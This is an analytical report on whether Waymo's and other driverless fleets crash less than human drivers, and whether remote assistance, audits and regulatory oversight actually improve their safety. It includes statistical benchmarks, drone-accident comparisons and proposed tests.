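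Comparing injury rates, though, doesn't require a huge fleet. Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and a fleet as safe as Waymo's could usually show a clear advantage over it within about three million miles. For a company of moderate size, publishing the mileage might therefore be enough to establish whether its fleet has fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

Early evidence suggests that driverless fleets on the same streets can have very different crash rates. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo's crash rate was below that of human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's was well above it. The comparison included minor crashes and covered only about a million Waymo miles and 750,000 Cruise miles.

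The federal data can also mislead people about which fleets they are studying. Waymo's reports list the operator of a driverless car as "none", while Cruise's listed a remote operator. Jang found that selecting only crashes from 2021 to 2024 with "none" as the operator returned 455 from Waymo and one from another company.

### How many miles would it take to compare deaths?

About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. If a fleet's true rate were the same, and deaths occurred independently, the chance of no deaths in $m$ miles would be $e^{-\lambda m}$, where $\lambda$ is the death rate per mile. To show with 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is lower, that chance has to be 5% or less:

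$$m \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.2 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 250 \text{ million miles.}$$

Even a much safer fleet could fail this test. If its true death rate were a fifth of the human rate, it would have only a 55% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death.

Waymo's vehicles have driven more than 250 million miles and have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding Tesla hit an empty Waymo that had stopped legally in San Francisco, in a crash that killed someone, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*. On September 14, 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. The motorcyclist died after another car struck him less than a second later and drove away, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident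 in Tempe Arizona* (2025).

There may have been one more fatal crash by June 2026 besides the two known cases, but probably not several. Waymo's count of three crashes with "serious injury or worse" includes any fatal ones, except those for which it was still waiting for a police report. Two of the three happened in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, which is consistent with the two known cases.

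With two deaths, the fleet needs about 525 million miles to pass the same test. But 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles is the wrong benchmark, because it has the same flaw as counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles. It divides deaths by the miles of every vehicle, while Waymo's count of two covers every fatal crash that involved one of its cars. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. On surface streets in Waymo's cities, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

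| Benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Expected in 271 million miles | Miles needed with no fatal crash | Miles needed with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths per mile | 1.2 | 3.3 | 250 million | 525 million |
| Drivers in fatal crashes, surface streets in Waymo's cities | 2.2 | 6.0 | 136 million | 286 million |

Waymo's cars have had two fatal crashes, about a third as many as expected under the better benchmark. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing two or fewer, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. One more fatal crash would raise that chance to about 15%.

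Other drivers apparently caused both crashes. Leaving them out would bring Waymo's count to zero, but the human benchmark would then also have to leave out every driver who was in a fatal crash without causing it. If that halved the benchmark, the fleet would need about 270 million miles with no deaths to show a lower rate than human drivers, which is almost exactly what it had driven.

The benchmark is also uncertain. Scanlon and colleagues found that drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes at 7.5 times the rate of drivers in Boston, so the result of a comparison depends on which cities and streets a fleet serves. Waymo doesn't claim a statistically significant reduction in deaths. It cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Those results depend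 on how accurately the simulations reproduce the crashes.

The serious-injury figures are better evidence, because serious and fatal crashes often have the same causes. Waymo had 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Its death rate is therefore likely lower too, though the data on deaths don't yet prove it. At about four million miles a week, Waymo's cars would have passed 286 million miles in late July 2026. If the next data release shows no further fatal crash, the fleet will meet the 95% standard against the IIHS benchmark but still fall far short of it against the national one.

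## Whether the oversight itself improves safety

It's tempting to credit the oversight for Waymo's low injury rate. Written out, the argument is:

1. Driverless fleets crash less than human drivers.
2. Companies and regulators oversee those fleets.
3. So the oversight makes the fleets safer.

The evidence supports the first statement for Waymo, though not yet for other companies, and the second is plainly true. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because an ADS that drove well by itself would produce the same crash record. It follows only if the same vehicles on the same roads would crash more under less oversight.

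### The missing comparison

No published study appears to test whether the oversight itself makes driverless vehicles safer. Waymo's papers and the IIHS study compare the cars with human drivers, as does a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which Jang describes. That study matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance against 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, and found the automated vehicles less likely to crash in most situations.

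Research on remote staff hasn't addressed this question either. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) offers a method for choosing between the two and applies it to trucks on highways. It leaves to future research whether a remote driver can safely take over from an ADS while the vehicle is moving. Rudin and colleagues recommend treating remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it adds no risk. Such evidence wouldn't have to show that remote assistance prevents crashes.

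Comparing companies doesn't show whether oversight improves safety. Cruise had far more remote assistants per car than Waymo does and a worse crash record, but the two companies had different driving systems, and a company whose cars often struggle will need more people to help them.

The right comparison also depends on the kind of oversight. To measure the effect of remote assistance, researchers should keep the driving software fixed and vary the assistance. Safety committees and recalls work mainly by changing the software, so keeping it fixed would hide most of their effect. To measure that effect, researchers should compare the fleet with one whose faults went unrepaired.

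### What the indirect evidence can prove

Without a direct comparison, the evidence comes from several weaker sources. The table ranks them by how well they can show whether oversight makes a fleet safer.

| Evidence | What it can prove | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Faults before and after a fix | The cars' behavior changed | Other things often changed at the same time |
| Outages | What the cars do when help is late | The roads are abnormal too |
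| Counts of remote errors | Help sometimes causes a wrong act | Nobody counts the mistakes that help prevented |
| Simulator studies | How workload affects people's performance | No real cars or crashes |
| Audits | A company follows stated practices | The practices may not prevent crashes |
| Experience in other fields | Which failures to expect | Different vehicles and tasks |

The school-bus fix is probably the best example of a successful correction, despite the violations that followed it. Waymo received about one citation per 1.2 million miles while its cars had the fault, but it has received none since March 2026, according to The Straits Times. Its fleet probably drove around 80 million miles from April to early November, excluding the summer vacation. At the old rate, that would have produced about 70 citations.

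The cars probably pass far fewer buses now. Chance can't explain a drop from 70 to none, and even if police were less alert to the problem, they would have had to miss nearly every case. Several updates may have caused the improvement. The drop also doesn't show which part of the oversight was responsible, since Waymo's monitoring staff, the school district, the police and NHTSA were all involved.

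During the San Francisco blackout, the cars ran the same software as the day before, but remote help was scarce and answers came late. There were many long stops but, according to Waymo, no incidents at the dark signals. This suggests that the main immediate benefit of remote assistance is to keep cars moving. It may also prevent collisions, but a blackout can't show that, because a car that waits for an answer doesn't make the mistake the answer would have prevented.

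Limiting where driverless cars operate can protect construction workers, since a car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. The effect on passengers is less clear. Some will still ride a Waymo on city streets, where its record is good, while others will take a human-driven car on the freeway. Without a freeway crash rate for Waymo, we can't tell whether these passengers are safer overall.

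### The TÜV SÜD audit

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited two of its programs over several months. TÜV SÜD had previously evaluated Waymo's program for first responders.

One audit covered Waymo's safety case program. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for public roads. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for making claims, finding evidence for them and managing the process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed the policies. The auditors concluded that the program met an international standard and the guidance of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium.

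The other audit covered remote assistance. TÜV SÜD examined Waymo's training and working practices, watched the operation in person for several days, and confirmed that the training and practices followed the AVSC's guidance on remote assistance.

The value of that confirmation depends on the guidance. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, describes a general process for providing it, and makes suggestions about training. It gives examples of situations that might trigger a request and data that might help an assistant answer. Its summary mentions no maximum error rate. A company could follow such guidance closely and still have assistants who often give wrong answers.

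Waymo's announcement gives no error rates, waiting times or crash results. It doesn't mention whether the auditors tested how staff would cope with a surge in requests, and the blackout came the next month. In January, an assistant gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. One mistake is compatible with excellent training, so it doesn't show that the auditors were wrong, but the public can learn little from a passed audit about how many mistakes staff make.

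The audit is still useful evidence that Waymo has a real training program, since an outsider went to see it. SAE International's newer *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) covers how companies should qualify and assess their assistants. An audit against it might come closer to measuring performance. Better still, an auditor could draw a random sample of answers from Waymo's logs, check them against the recordings and publish the share that were wrong.

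### Lessons from military drones

Missy Cummings, who studied drone operators at work as a PhD student, argues that robotaxi companies are repeating mistakes the US military made with its early drones. Her five lessons, summarized by Axios, concern delay, design, workload, training and planning for emergencies.

Cummings (2010) wrote that the Army trained people to operate drones in about 10 weeks, while the Air Force required two years of pilot training to control the same aircraft. Army operators gave commands by pointing and clicking, but Air Force pilots flew by joystick, which is riskier when the video and controls lag. She attributed roughly half of all accidents involving the Predator, an Air Force drone, to pilot error.

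This resembles the difference between remote assistance and remote driving, and Tesla's five crashes under remote control fit the pattern. But showing that joysticks caused more accidents would require comparing the Predator figure with the Army's accident rate for the same aircraft.

Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, counted accidents for five military drones.

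| Drone | How people controlled it | Accidents | Involving human factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | By sight for takeoff and landing, then with knobs | 32 | 15 (47%) |
| Shadow | Automated landing, menus in flight | 24 | 5 (21%) |
| Pioneer | Landing by sight, autopilot or joystick in flight | 239 | 68 (28%) |
| Predator | Joystick and pedals, with a camera view | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Global Hawk | Flight programmed in advance | 3 | 1 (33%) |

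The Predator, which pilots flew most like an ordinary plane, had the highest share of accidents involving human factors. Williams had data on only the most serious accidents for the two Air Force drones, the Predator and the Global Hawk, so their figures aren't fully comparable with the others. For most of the drones, mechanical and electrical failures mattered at least as much as human error. The Shadow's automated landing system removed the need for a pilot beside the runway, but it played a part in six accidents, one more than human factors did.

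Other counts vary widely. Aviation Today's *Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005) reports a study that found human factors in 133 of 221 military drone accidents, or 60%. The Pentagon had earlier put the share at 17%, and other studies at 34% to 51%. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, the research psychologist Robert Nullmeyer attributes 83% of recent Predator mishaps to human error, after a period when equipment problems had dominated.

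A high share of accidents attributed to human error doesn't show that people made the drones more dangerous overall. If engineers make the engines more reliable, human error will account for a larger share of the remaining accidents even if the pilots fly as well as before. Like counts of remote assistants' errors, these figures also leave out the accidents that people prevented.

The individual accidents may be more useful than the percentages. In one, a crew sent a command to shut off the engine of a damaged Shadow drone, but its broken antenna didn't receive it. The crew then took control of another Shadow coming in to land. The pending command went to the second aircraft, which crashed. Waymo's assistants also move from one vehicle to the next, so their software has to keep an answer meant for one car from reaching another.

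Such design problems seem to recur. On the Predator, the keys that controlled the lights were almost the same as those that cut the engine. Cummings told Axios that some companies now steer automated shuttles with video game controllers, and that confusion about which mode the vehicle was in contributed to a recent crash in Orlando.

Cummings warns that remote staff can have too much to do in an emergency and too little at other times. In Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), she describes measuring people's brain activity during four hours of simulated driving. It dropped after about 20 minutes on average, even though they were doing the driving. This finding applies most directly to safety drivers and others who must watch a vehicle continuously. Assistants who answer separate requests have a different job, although waiting for the next request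 can also be dull.

When Cummings drew these lessons in March, she noted that no regulations covered remote operators' qualifications. California has since introduced some. The lesson about emergencies is harder to apply to cars, because a drone that loses contact may fly to a safe area or land by itself, while a car in a traffic jam may have nowhere to go.

The drone record is good evidence that remote operation creates new kinds of accident and that better displays and controls can prevent some of them. It can't show whether remote help for a driverless car does more good than harm, because that depends on how often the car and the remote assistant are each wrong.

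### A model of help and error

Suppose that a fleet sends 10,000 requests for help. In 2% of them, the car would do something wrong if it had to decide alone. Assistants answer 0.5% wrongly, and the car rejects 40% of the bad advice. (All the numbers here are invented, because the companies don't publish the real ones.)

Without help, the cars would make 200 mistakes. The assistants give 50 wrong answers and the cars reject 20 of them, so 30 mistakes remain. Help therefore prevents 170 mistakes, or 85%.

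If the assistants instead err in 3% of cases, they give 300 wrong answers. The cars reject 120 and act on 180, so help prevents only 20 mistakes. In general, if $a$ is the car's error rate alone, $e$ the assistants' error rate and $r$ the share of bad advice the car rejects, help reduces mistakes only when

$$e(1-r) < a.$$

With these numbers, the assistants make the fleet safer only if they err in fewer than 3.3% of cases. If the car rejected no bad advice, the limit would be 2%, and assistants who erred in 3% of cases would make the fleet less safe than it would be without them.

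The car's ability to reject bad advice therefore matters a great deal. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026), Koopman answers the claim that the computer rejects bad advice with "Apparently not for school buses", referring to the Austin case. A car may reject 40% of bad advice overall but almost none in the cases it has most trouble interpreting, which are also the ones where it needs advice.

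Making the car more likely to reject advice protects it from bad answers, but can also lead it to reject good ones. In the 200 cases where the car would be wrong alone, good advice contradicts its own assessment. If it rejected 40% of that good advice too, about 80 mistakes would return, and the benefit would shrink from 170 to about 90.

Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. If the 170 mistakes the assistants prevented were mostly awkward parking choices, and the 30 that remained included cars running red lights, the help might make the fleet more dangerous.

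The model also leaves out everything the car does without asking for help. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman asks what happens when a system fails to seek help. If the same cars made another 300 mistakes in scenes they were confident about, remote assistance would reduce the total from 500 to 330, a drop of 34% instead of 85%. Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes may have been mistakes of this kind.

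Even when the car sends a request for help, the connection has to work, and a skilled person has to be available, understand the scene and have the authority to act. If each of those four conditions held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 96% of the time.

### Compared with a car that stays stopped

Without help, a cautious car would stay where it was until the scene cleared or a crew arrived, rather than guess. It would make no wrong moves, so by the count above it would do better than even good assistants. But it would block traffic, and other drivers might run into it or swerve around it. Tandon and colleagues cite cases in which stationary driverless cars blocked human drivers' view of the road ahead.

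To compare the options, the model needs a few more invented numbers:

- The cautious car waits 10 minutes on average, and a car with remote help waits 15 seconds.
- A car standing in a lane causes one crash for every 200 hours it stands there.
- One wrong move in 10 leads to a crash.

| Policy for 10,000 requests | Wrong moves | Hours stopped | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car decides alone | 200 | About 0 | 20 |
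| Remote help, staff err in 0.5% | 30 | 42 | 3.2 |
| Remote help, staff err in 3% | 180 | 42 | 18.2 |
| Car stays stopped | 0 | 1,667 | 8.3 |

Good assistants are still the best option. Poor ones are slightly better than letting the car guess, but they cause more than twice as many crashes as having the car wait. Assistants must have an error rate below about 1.4% to cause fewer crashes than a car that waits, and below 3.3% to do better than one that guesses.

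The stationary cars also block lanes for 40 times as long as the cars that get help, which could delay an ambulance. A city might accept a few extra minor collisions to avoid these blockages, but probably not extra injuries to pedestrians.

A company can set different policies for different kinds of request. Assistants may be nearly perfect at judging whether a cabin is empty and much worse at judging whether a distant signal is flashing. The car could act on one assistant's answer about the cabin but stay stopped at the signal unless two people agreed. To set such policies, the company needs a separate error rate for each kind of question, because an overall average could hide a dangerously high one.

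### Has enforcement changed how the cars drive?

It isn't yet possible to tell whether the cars have obeyed traffic law better since California's notices of noncompliance began in July 2026, because the same problem of comparison applies.

The available crash figures don't show whether oversight improves safety. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California this year as of November 19, 536 of them involving Waymo. Without the miles driven before and after July 1, the count mostly shows that Waymo has the largest fleet. The Los Angeles Times found a falling crash rate, but that doesn't settle the question either, because most traffic violations don't end in a crash.

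The freeway incidents in the fall happened after the notices began, but that isn't strong evidence that the notices don't work, because a penalty can't prevent a mistake that the car doesn't detect. A notice can make the company look for the cause, but engineers still have to find a fix that works. CBS News reports that the DMV noted the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective work.

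Waymo's run of months without a school bus citation began before the notices were introduced in July 2026. Anyone who compared the second half of 2026 with the fall of 2025 might therefore credit the notices with an improvement that came earlier.

Comparing California with Arizona or Georgia, where California's notices don't apply, would remove some of these problems but create another. If a notice in San Francisco led Waymo to correct its software, the cars in Phoenix and Atlanta would receive the correction too. Driving would improve equally in all three states, so the comparison would wrongly suggest that the notice had no effect.

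It would be better for the DMV to ask, for each notice, whether the company already knew about the problem, what it changed and when. Cameras that record every vehicle, such as those on school buses, could then show whether that violation became rarer. This would also test Koopman's view, reported by Speedway Media, that the notices matter if they let the DMV act on patterns. If companies already knew about nearly every violation that officers reported, the notices would add little information, though they might still put pressure on the companies.

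### Tests that could settle the question

A company could estimate its assistants' error rate without knowing the right answers by having two of them answer the same request without seeing each other's answers, and sending the car only one answer. For yes-or-no questions, if each assistant errs independently at rate $e$, the two will disagree in a share $2e(1-e)$ of cases. An error rate of 0.5% would produce about 100 disagreements in 10,000 requests.

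The estimate would be too low if both assistants tended to make the same mistake, for example because the image was blurry. So a reviewer with the full recording should also check a random sample of the cases where the assistants agreed. The company wouldn't need to double its staff, because it could send a small share of requests to a second person during quiet hours. But it would also need some tests at busy times, when errors are probably more common.

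A more informative test would log the car's own choice just before it received the answer. Reviewers could later judge both the car's choice and the assistant's. If the model's first set of numbers were right and the two made mistakes independently, 10,000 requests would divide like this:

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Car right** | 9,751 | 49 |
| **Car wrong** | 199 | 1 |

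Only the 199 cases where help could correct the car and the 49 where it could mislead the car matter for the comparison. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include about 20 of the first kind and 5 of the second. If help made no difference on balance, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance in about one in 250 samples. Reviewing 1,000 requests would therefore usually be enough to detect a difference this large, and a large fleet might produce that many in a day.

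To judge whether the advice helped, reviewers would have to estimate what the car would have done without it, and a car that waits a few seconds may work out the right answer by itself. Logging the car's choice both when it sends the request and when the answer arrives would show whether that happened. Engineers could also replay the scene in a simulator with and without the advice, although simulated people and vehicles may not react as real ones would.

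A company could fairly test a limit by introducing it in some cities before others, in random order. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas. However, Waymo chose those five, and they may differ from the other eight in ways that affect safety. Waymo's nationwide suspension in November was a sensible precaution, but it left researchers without other cities to compare with California.

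Five cities are too few for random selection to balance out their differences. A company could instead switch the limit on and off in alternate weeks in each city. Suppose Waymo wanted to know whether keeping cars off freeways with scheduled night construction would halve the number of times its cars enter closed lanes. They did so 11 times in 39 days in the fall. A test with a good chance of detecting the difference would need about 68 entries, which would take most of a year at that rate.

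Waymo could run the comparison in its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, since nobody should let driverless cars enter construction zones for a year to find out. It could count every takeover in which the car was about to enter a closure. A few staged closures on a test track would add cases much faster, though they might be easier for the cars to recognize than a real closure at night.
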